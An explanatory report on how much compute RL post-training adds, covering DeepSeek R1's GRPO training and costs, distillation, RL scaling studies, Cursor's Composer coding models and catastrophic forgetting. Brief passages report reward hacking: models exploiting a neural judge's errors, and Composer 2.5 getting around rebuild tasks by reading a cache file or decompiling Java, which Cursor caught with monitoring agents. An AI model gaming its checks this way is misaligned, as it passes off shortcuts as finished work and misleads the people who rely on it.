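DeepSeek-V4, a new base model that DeepSeek pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, has a context of one million tokens. Some of its layers compress the stored keys and values, then apply sparse attention to the compressed entries. Other layers compress the keys and values much more and attend to all the resulting entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a context of one million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values that V3.2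 would need. *SPIN* (2026) reports that compression cuts the number of entries the indexer must score by a factor of four, but that the indexer still causes much of the delay between output tokens at contexts of 512K to one million tokens. *SPIN* raised V4's output by 13.9% by using scores from earlier steps to skip tokens that are unlikely to matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps compressed sparse attention in most layers and replaces the indexer with a hierarchical one.

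## Reasoning added by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used the V3 base to build R1, released in January 2025. R1 has the same architecture as V3 but writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It gained this ability mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3. Accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to almost 80%.

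Small models can acquire similar reasoning ability by training on a larger model's answers, which takes far less compute than reinforcement learning (RL). Larger base models learn more from each unit of RL compute, but the advantage shrinks beyond about 32 billion parameters.

### How the model learns from checked answers

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by RL alone, without showing it any worked examples. The revised version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the procedure:

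1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for marking clearly where its reasoning ends and its answer begins.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the other scores in the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

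The comparison in the third step uses a simple formula:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

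This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute and memory that the second network would need. It also limits how much the model can change in one update and penalises the model for diverging from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

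Each training step used 32 questions, and R1-Zero wrote about 16 answers to each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The answers grew longer as training went on, and the model checked its work and tried alternatives more often, although nobody had shown it how. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems. R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

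The procedure depends on reliable scoring. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge reasoning, because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. When it trained a model against a network that rated helpfulness, the ratings rose while performance on programming problems fell. Tasks such as writing have no simple rule for a correct answer, so R1's cost is a poor basis for estimating what it would take to improve a model at them. Slow scoring is also an obstacle. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified.

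R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the V3 base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before running RL again. The resulting model wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. The company fine-tuned the base on these and 200,000 other examples, then ran another 1,700 steps of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but it scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%.

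### Where the $294,000 went

DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025 in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The dollar figures again assume $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
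| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some reports give the number of chips as 648, apparently because the multiplication sign dropped out of "64*8". That many chips would have cost about $370,000.

The total is 5.5% of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. It is slightly more than DeepSeek used to extend V3's context, and 29 times what it used for V3's own post-training.

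R1-Zero's RL run took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training, but it used a much smaller share of the FLOP. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on each one once took between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP by the RL formula, or 0.2% to 0.5% of V3's pre-training compute. By this estimate, a GPU-hour of RL did between a twentieth and an eighth as much computation as a GPU-hour of pre-training.

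Some of the difference comes from attention, which the formula leaves out. Most of it probably comes from slow answer generation, since a few very long answers can delay a whole batch. DeepSeek sped up generation by having the model draft several tokens ahead, and ran the slow checking programs while the chips did other work.

Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, Epoch AI estimated that the first RL phase used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million. It took the number of questions and answers per step from an earlier DeepSeek project, and so assumed about 100 times as many answers as R1-Zero generated. Its dollar figure was only five times too high because it also assumed that the chips would work as efficiently as in pre-training, which offset part of the error.

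The $294,000 excludes the training of V3 and a pilot project that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. On AIME, R1 scored 64 points higher than the untuned base, which scored 15.6%, but 41 points higher than the finished V3, which had been through its own post-training and scored 39.2%. The 41-point gap may understate the improvement, because V3's post-training had already used examples written by a model of the R1 series. An untuned base may fail to finish an answer or state it in the required form, so some of the 64-point gap may come from learning to present answers that the model could already find.

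### Teaching small models from a larger model's answers

DeepSeek also used R1's fine-tuning data to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers. DeepSeek used no RL at this stage and fine-tuned each student for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each.

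One pass is therefore about 4.3 billion tokens. By the training formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student takes a total of 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours at 30% of the chip's rated speed. At $2 an hour, it costs $3,000 to $4,600, under 2% of what R1 cost.

In its original January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek said the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME. A Qwen base model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's RL procedure directly to it. A small model thus learned more from a strong teacher's solutions than from its own trial and error.

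Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a version of Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% when they made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

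The $14 covers only the last step. The researchers had collected 59,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning, then selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and raised the score to 53.3%, which is one more correct answer on a test of 30 problems. Selecting 1,000 questions saved almost all of the training compute, but the researchers needed the large collection to select from. The $14 also excludes the cost of Gemini and of a Qwen model that could already solve a quarter of the problems.

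The result also fell well short of the 72.6% that DeepSeek's student reached with 800 times as many examples. The $14 is best understood as the cost of copying part of an ability that another developer had already paid to create. This still matters for the spread of reasoning models, because anyone with access to a teacher's full reasoning can make such a copy. Epoch AI suggests that this is why companies such as OpenAI might want to keep their models' reasoning secret.

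### Whether larger bases need less reinforcement learning

A better base model should reduce the compute RL needs because it succeeds more often. With 16 attempts at a question, a model that solves it 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at 0.1%. Nearly all the compute for the weaker models goes to groups of answers that teach them nothing, because none are correct. Epoch AI makes the same point about R1 and considers getting a good, cheap base model to be most of the difficulty in making this kind of RL work.

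Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size. They fine-tuned 63 models with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on 500 problems held back from training. For each size, they fitted a formula to the error rate L, the share of problems that the model got wrong:

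log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

X is either the training compute or the number of training problems. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the learning efficiency, which determines how fast the error rate falls as X grows. The efficiency depends on the number of parameters N:

k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

K_max is the highest efficiency that a model of any size could reach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of K_max. For untuned Qwen models and training compute, one fit gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The table shows how much more RL compute each model needs to reduce its error rate by a tenth, calculated from these values.

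| Parameters | Learning efficiency k | Increase in compute for a tenth fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 66 times |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 9.4 times |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 4.5 times |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 3.0 times |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 2.5 times |
| No limit | 0.135 | 2.2 times |

Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters halves the required increase, but going from 32 to 72 billion lowers it by only a sixth, and no further growth in size could bring it below 2.2. Larger models also learned more from each problem, though this gain also leveled off as size increased.

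Up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error rates at any given amount of compute. But the 72-billion-parameter model did worse at small budgets than the 32-billion-parameter model, which could take more training steps for the same compute, and did better only at larger budgets. After training, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models that had started untuned solved 54.0% and 60.7% of the test problems. The versions that Qwen's developers had already tuned to follow instructions solved 59.0% and 61.7%.

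Model family mattered as well as size. The same formula fitted models from the Llama 3 family, but with a lower K_max. According to the fitted values, the 70-billion-parameter Llama learned about as efficiently as an instruction-tuned Qwen model of 26 billion parameters would. The most likely reason is that the two families learned different things in pre-training, so a developer can make later RL more efficient by choosing better pre-training data as well as by building a larger model.

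N₀ ranges from 8.5 to 28 billion depending on the model family and fitting method. The experiments included no model above 72 billion parameters to test the flattening, and no mixture-of-experts models, the type to which R1 belongs. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, an eighth of R1-Zero's initial limit, so the experiments did not cover very long reasoning. The compute figures count 6N FLOP per token, with no separate term for generating the answers. This omission matters little when comparing model sizes, but it understates total compute.

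Tan and colleagues also found that the training improved accuracy on other mathematics tests, both easier and harder, but barely improved it on programming and science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. DeepSeek's R1 improved in more fields, but its RL data also covered more fields. A developer who wants reasoning in several subjects therefore probably has to pay for problems with checkable answers in each.

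In reinforcement learning runs of equal length, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times gave about the same results as using new problems throughout. The models clearly overfit only at 100 repetitions, meaning they learned the particular problems at the expense of general skill.

### Ceilings, and how to divide the compute

In the formula above, more RL always reduces the error rate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) instead fits S-shaped curves, in which performance levels off at a ceiling. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times what R1 took, and one run reached 100,000 GPU-hours. Some choices of method changed the ceiling, while others changed only how quickly a model approached it.

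Their results favour larger base models more strongly. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters had a much higher ceiling than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. But the two models differed in more than size, and both are in the size range where Tan and colleagues also found large gains.

Tan and colleagues also tried an S-shaped formula, which estimates the most that RL could reduce the error rate of a model of each size. The maximum reduction was 7 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 19 at 7 billion, 25 at 14 billion and 33 at 32 billion, but 31 at 72 billion. These estimates come from only the first 30% of training, so the small drop at 72 billion may not be real. They do suggest that the benefit of size levels off for the total improvement from RL, as well as for its speed.

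Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied how large a model should be for a given amount of RL compute in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained game-playing agents from scratch in two environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.44 in one and 0.43 in the other. At those rates, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 2.7 times larger on 3.7 times as much experience.

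In Craftax, the larger of two models did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think that at the middle budget the agents were giving up fighting enemies and learning to enter the dungeon, which took more practice but no extra capacity. These agents are tiny and had no pre-training, so the exponents don't carry over to language models. But the result resembles the early lead of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, since in both cases the smaller model benefited from more training for the same compute.

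A developer also has to divide the compute budget between writing answers, scoring them and learning from them. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) varied this division for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using LoRA modules on a frozen base. When simple rules scored the answers, the 3-billion-parameter model earned the highest rewards with about 72% of the compute going to learning. When a second neural network scored the reasoning step by step, the best share for learning was about 44%, mainly because the scoring network used part of the budget.

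The compute-intensive scoring made little difference to the final results. On two mathematics tests, the best model trained with the scoring network averaged 71.4%, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained only on whether the final answer was right. With 500 test questions in all, a gap that small could easily be chance. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim that their percentages hold for other models or tasks.

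In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, Tan and colleagues found that the models learned most from each question when they generated 32 answers to it. When compute was limited, generating fewer answers worked better because the models could work through more questions.

### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning (RL) adds. Some think the model can already reason after pre-training and RL only makes it do so reliably, which is called elicitation. Others think RL can produce abilities the base model did not have.

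DeepSeek's researchers lean towards elicitation, concluding that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning and that the key to unlocking it is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. They add that V3's pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. The data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

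The most direct evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), which gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. RL may raise that rate to 80%, but it can also make the model stop using approaches that occasionally worked on other problems.

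One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful answers to hard problems and found valid reasoning, which partly answers the objection.

Other results also point to elicitation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem and raised its accuracy on a standard test from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem can't teach that much mathematics, so the training probably drew out ability the model already had. The success of *s1* with 1,000 examples fits the same explanation, as does the finding that repeated problems are nearly as useful as new ones.

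The case that RL can add new abilities rests on longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. It improved most on the tasks where the starting model was weakest. Short runs on mathematics, which the base model already knows well, may therefore fail to show what RL can do. Game-playing systems are a clearer example of RL adding abilities. AlphaGo Zero had no pre-training, so everything it knew about Go came from RL and search.

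The two views are closer than they sound, because a very low success rate is in practice the same as none. An attempt of 5,000 tokens by a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters takes 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, finding a correct answer takes 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If one in a million succeeds, it takes 3.7 × 10²⁰, so finding 50 such answers would take more compute than the whole R1-Zero run probably did. An ability that rare is in some sense present in the base model, but a developer would need almost as much compute as if it were absent.

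If RL mainly elicits abilities the base model already has, adding reasoning should continue to cost little relative to training the base. It should also cost less as bases improve, because a model that succeeds ten times as often produces each correct answer at a tenth of the cost. But once a model reliably did what its base could do occasionally, further progress would require more pre-training or a better teacher. R1's 5.5% would then be the cost of making an ability usable after DeepSeek had mostly developed it by training V3.

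If long RL creates abilities, developers have a reason to keep putting compute into it. *ProRL* took about 16,000 GPU-hours for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That is roughly a tenth of the time needed to pre-train its Qwen base, or twice R1's share, if the base was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens at 30% of the chips' rated speed. On this view, RL compute would rise relative to pre-training compute as developers turned to harder tasks, and for some coding agents it has already passed 100% of pre-training compute.

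The evidence so far supports the view that short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics elicit abilities the base model already has, since models improved a lot quickly and from little data. The evidence for this view is weaker for long runs on tasks that the base model rarely or never completes, because few researchers outside the largest companies can afford such runs.

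## Coding agents that cost more than their base model

DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training its base model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, released three Composer coding models in the first half of 2026, each made by training an existing base model further. It reports that this further training took more compute than the base model's training in every case, and nearly six times as much for the latest model. The Composer models are the main evidence against a general fall in the compute needed to add capabilities, although Cursor's figures are less exact than they look. SpaceX has since bought the company and renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

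### Three releases and their cost shares

Cursor released Composer 1.5 in February 2026. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (Cursor, 2026) reports that the company scaled RL twentyfold on the same unnamed base model as Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. The cost share is therefore above 100%. If RL made up nearly all of that post-training, and post-training compute only just exceeded pre-training compute, then Composer 1, with a twentieth of the RL, had a cost share of about 5%, close to R1's.

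For Composer 2, released in March, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, the open model that Moonshot had trained on text and images together. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, and Cursor says that 85% of its compute went into additional training and RL. The cost shares are

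Composer 2: 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

Composer 2.5: 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7

Because the base was the same, the compute that Cursor added grew by a factor of about 1.9 between the two.

These statements come from Cursor, which had a reason to stress its own contribution. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and that Robinson gave his figure after users noticed. Willison (2026) quotes a message from Moonshot that also describes Cursor's RL as "high-compute" but gives no number.

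The shares also depend on Cursor's estimate of how much compute Moonshot used to train the base model. By the training formula, Moonshot used about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of it on text alone and half on the mixed stage and the context extension. If Cursor counted only one of those halves, the true shares are about 1.5 and 2.8. Composer 2's share would fall to 1 only if Cursor had underestimated the base model's compute by a factor of three.

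A larger uncertainty is the unit, because Cursor does not specify whether "compute" means FLOP or chip-hours. Three times the base model's pre-training compute is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the RL formula, each token takes about 8N FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2N where a reference copy of the model also has to process each answer. With K2.5's 32 billion active parameters, that much compute would be enough for about 70 trillion tokens of attempts at 8N per token, more than twice K2.5's pre-training data. The extra compute for attention over long attempts could cut that number several-fold, but it would still be very large.

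A share of 3 is easier to believe in chip-hours than in FLOP, because RL does much less computation per chip-hour than pre-training. If Cursor's training was all RL and ran no more efficiently than R1-Zero's, a share of 3 in chip-hours would be only 0.15 to 0.38 in FLOP. The chip-hour share would still be more than fifty times R1's 5.5%, which is also a share of GPU-hours.

### Continued pre-training, then RL in a copy of the product

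In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's research team describes two phases of training. The first continued pre-training, mostly on code. Most of this phase used sequences of 32,000 tokens. The team then trained on 256,000-token sequences for a shorter stage and briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks.

The second phase is RL in an imitation of the product:

1. A virtual machine starts with a copy of a software project, and the model receives a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
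2. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the code or the web. It uses the same kinds of tools as the finished product, and Cursor ran a second copy of its own servers to supply them.
3. The model makes several attempts at the task, which does not come up again. Each attempt earns a reward for correct, concise and well-structured code, with deductions for unnecessary length and badly used tools.

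From there the training algorithm works much like DeepSeek's GRPO, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every attempt in a group is correct, the rewards differ only slightly, because of style or length, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn those differences into large changes to the model.

Much of the compute is due to the length of the attempts, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Generating and learning from one 200,000-token attempt takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on K2.5. R1-Zero used 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 5,000-token answer, about a thirty-fifth as much, even though it has more active parameters. Running the virtual machines takes additional computing that the model's FLOP count doesn't include. Each of Cursor's clusters can start more than 500 virtual machines a second and manages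 hundreds of thousands.

### Whether a better base makes RL more productive

Scaling up base models could still lower the cost of a coding agent if a better base model makes each step of RL more effective. Cursor's researchers tested a version of this idea on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They continued its pre-training on code with three different amounts of compute, fine-tuned the resulting models on the same small dataset, and gave each an identical RL run. Models with lower loss before RL had higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

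This supports the idea that knowledge gained in pre-training carries over into RL, and it agrees with the difference Tan and colleagues found between the Qwen and Llama families. But the evidence is limited to three versions of one model. These versions differed in how much code they had trained on, not in size, so a larger general-purpose base might not have the same effect.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the better base saved compute overall. In Composer 2's continued pre-training, loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each equal reduction in loss required multiplying compute by the same factor. The extra pre-training saves compute overall only if it uses less than the RL steps it replaces. Nobody outside Cursor can check this, because the company has not published how it split Composer 2's compute between the two phases.

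The split between continued pre-training and RL also affects the addition's share of compute, because continued pre-training can count as part of the addition or as an improvement to the base. If it took half of Cursor's compute for Composer 2, RL alone would have used 1.5 times as much compute as K2.5's original pre-training, but only 0.6 times as much as the original and continued pre-training combined.

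Cursor chose K2.5 as its base even though DeepSeek-V3.2 had a total loss about 15% lower on the company's private code and was better at keeping track of a file through many edits. K2.5 scored higher on factual questions about programming (83.2% to 68.9%) and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The researchers ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents because RL can change those scores so much that they poorly predict the final result.

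The report is also relevant to the dispute over whether RL creates new abilities or draws out existing ones. During Composer 2's RL, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems rather than only favoring ones it already had. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' results only if Cursor allowed dozens or hundreds of attempts. Cursor's run was also far longer than most academic ones.

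### What each further multiple of compute bought

The table shows results on two public programming benchmarks and on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. CursorBench tasks have short, vague descriptions and need a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 for the SWE-bench tests. CursorBench 3.1 is harder than version 3, so their scores are not comparable.

| Model | Cost share | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 |
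|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | about 0.05 (estimate) | 56.9% | 40.0% | 38.0% | |
| Composer 1.5 | above 1 | 65.9% | 47.9% | 44.2% | |
| Kimi K2.5, as released | | 65.1% | 47.3% | 36.0% | |
| Composer 2 | about 3 | 73.7% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| Composer 2.5 | about 5.7 | 79.8% | 69.3% | | 63.2% |

Composer 1.5 was trained with twenty times as much RL as Composer 1 and scored 6 to 9 points higher. It failed about a fifth fewer tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual and a tenth fewer on CursorBench. This is a small gain for so much more training, but it isn't unusual, since the CursorBench result falls between those of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

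The gain from K2.5 to Composer 2 depends on the test. On CursorBench it was 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual it was 8.6 points when Cursor ran K2.5 in its own scaffold, but only 0.7 points against the 73.0% that Moonshot reports for K2.5. On Terminal-Bench it was 14.4 points, or 10.9 against Moonshot's figure. Cursor trained and tested Composer 2 in the same scaffold, so part of the training's benefit was a closer fit to Cursor's own product. That is useful to Cursor, but it makes the gains weaker evidence of improvement in programming generally.

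Composer 2.5 scored 6 to 11 points higher than Composer 2 on all three tests, removing 20% to 23% of the remaining errors. Extra compute alone probably cannot account for this. Even at the highest learning efficiency in Tan and colleagues' fit, 1.9 times the compute would remove only about 8% of errors. This comparison is rough because Tan and colleagues studied mathematics, and the RL part of Cursor's compute budget may have grown by a larger factor than the whole budget. Cursor also changed its training method. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and gave the model written hints at the points where an attempt had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools after it called one that did not exist.

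Composer 2.5 performs well in outside testing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on a coding-agent index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, each in its maker's own scaffold.

### A higher price, or a larger purchase

The cost share rose from about 0.05 to 5.7. Most of the evidence suggests that this happened because Cursor chose to buy much more coding ability, rather than because the same ability had become more expensive to add.

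According to Cursor, Composer 1.5 quickly passed Composer 1's level during training and then kept improving, so most of the compute went toward results that Composer 1 had never reached. The table shows that K2.5, as Moonshot released it, came within a point of Composer 1.5 on both public benchmarks when run in Cursor's scaffold. Cursor had used more than a base model's worth of compute to reach that level, while K2.5 was free to download and reached it without further training. However, K2.5 was 8 points behind on CursorBench, and Moonshot had also done its own post-training.

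Cursor has not published the most useful figure, the amount of RL compute at which the K2.5-based model passed Composer 1.5's score of 44.2% on CursorBench. If it was less than Composer 1.5 had needed, the better base model reduced the RL compute required to reach that score.

Each further gain seems to take more compute. Composer 1.5's 9 extra points on SWE-bench Multilingual took roughly as much compute as one base model. Composer 2.5's 6 extra points took 2.7 times K2.5's pre-training compute, on top of what Composer 2 had used. The comparison is rough because the base models differ and later points are harder to gain, but the trend has a clear mechanism. As the model improves, it solves most of its training problems on every attempt and learns little from them.

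Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks throughout Composer 2.5's training. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. The model sometimes found ways around the work, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and another time by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to catch such cases, which is another cost that grows with the scale of RL.

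DeepSeek's spending on post-training also rose relative to pre-training from V3 to R1 and V3.2, though by much less, and here too the extra spending produced better results each time.

### Why Cursor then trained a model from scratch

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had already said that it formed the partnership because each increase in compute had given it a more capable model and a shortage of compute was holding it back.

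These shares of compute help explain why an open base had become less attractive. Starting from K2.5 saved Cursor 15% of Composer 2.5's total compute, but the same base would save only 1.5% in a run ten times as large. For that saving, Cursor would have to accept Moonshot's choices of size, architecture and training data. According to the technical report, Composer 2 is probably smaller than competing models of similar ability, and experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that a larger base can raise the maximum performance RL reaches.

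The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June that Cursor's new model was comparable in size to the leading Opus and GPT models, used ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models, and would handle tasks beyond coding. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, trained alongside Cursor, on 8 July. Grok 4.5 fits the description, although Cursor's announcement does not identify it as the model promised in May.

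Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens recording how people and agents work with code, along with research papers and scientific problems. That is far more than a final fine-tuning stage would normally use, so much of the material for coding agents had probably moved into the training of the base model.

Grok 4.5 does not yet show whether a larger base model needs less RL to become a good coding agent. Cursor left its CursorBench score out of the announcement because an earlier copy of Cursor's own code was accidentally included in the training data. Cursor is also continuing with the cheaper approach. It still offers Composer 2.5 and plans more models of that size.

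## When one addition damages the rest of the model

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 for one kind of work, so it could accept some loss of ability elsewhere. A developer that adds programming, vision and reasoning to one general model has less freedom, because each round of training changes parameters that earlier abilities depend on. The model can then lose those abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind saw this in Flamingo when it did not freeze the language model. Pre-training a small model for longer can make forgetting worse, but making the model larger does not seem to, so the effect of more compute depends on how the developer uses it.

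### How new training erases old abilities

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters in whatever way lowers the loss on the new data. If the new data contain no history questions, nothing in the training penalizes a change that makes the model worse at history.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open 1-billion-parameter models to follow instructions, then tested them on six unrelated tasks. All four models lost some of their general ability.

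### Longer pre-training, worse results

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a better base model is still better after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the parameters, and for each checkpoint they chose the rate that gave the best results on the new task.

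Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but after it, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training did not improve the fine-tuned model overall. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

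Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drop is only 2% to 3%. The drop matters because developers normally expect more pre-training to help.

Sometimes the damage was limited to the model's existing abilities. When the researchers added vision to the same checkpoints using LLaVA's method, scores on visual tasks kept rising with longer pre-training. But the later checkpoints lost more of their ability with text, and they ended up performing worse than earlier ones on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

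### Why a well-trained model is easier to damage

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Instead of training them on a new task, they then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text.

The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early in pre-training, the model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so extra training still helped the noisy version. Later, its sensitivity grew faster than it improved, and the noisy version got worse. With more noise, this turning point came earlier.

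Fine-tuning on mathematics, code and question answering followed the same pattern when every model used the same learning rate. Choosing the best learning rate for each model only partly helped. Long pre-training still made the fine-tuned model worse at the new task for two of the six tasks, and worse at predicting web text for four.

A simplified network of two layers shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. For a pattern of strength σ, in a network of width d with noise of variance γ², the researchers derive

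change in the noisy network's error ≥ 2dγ²σ − σ²

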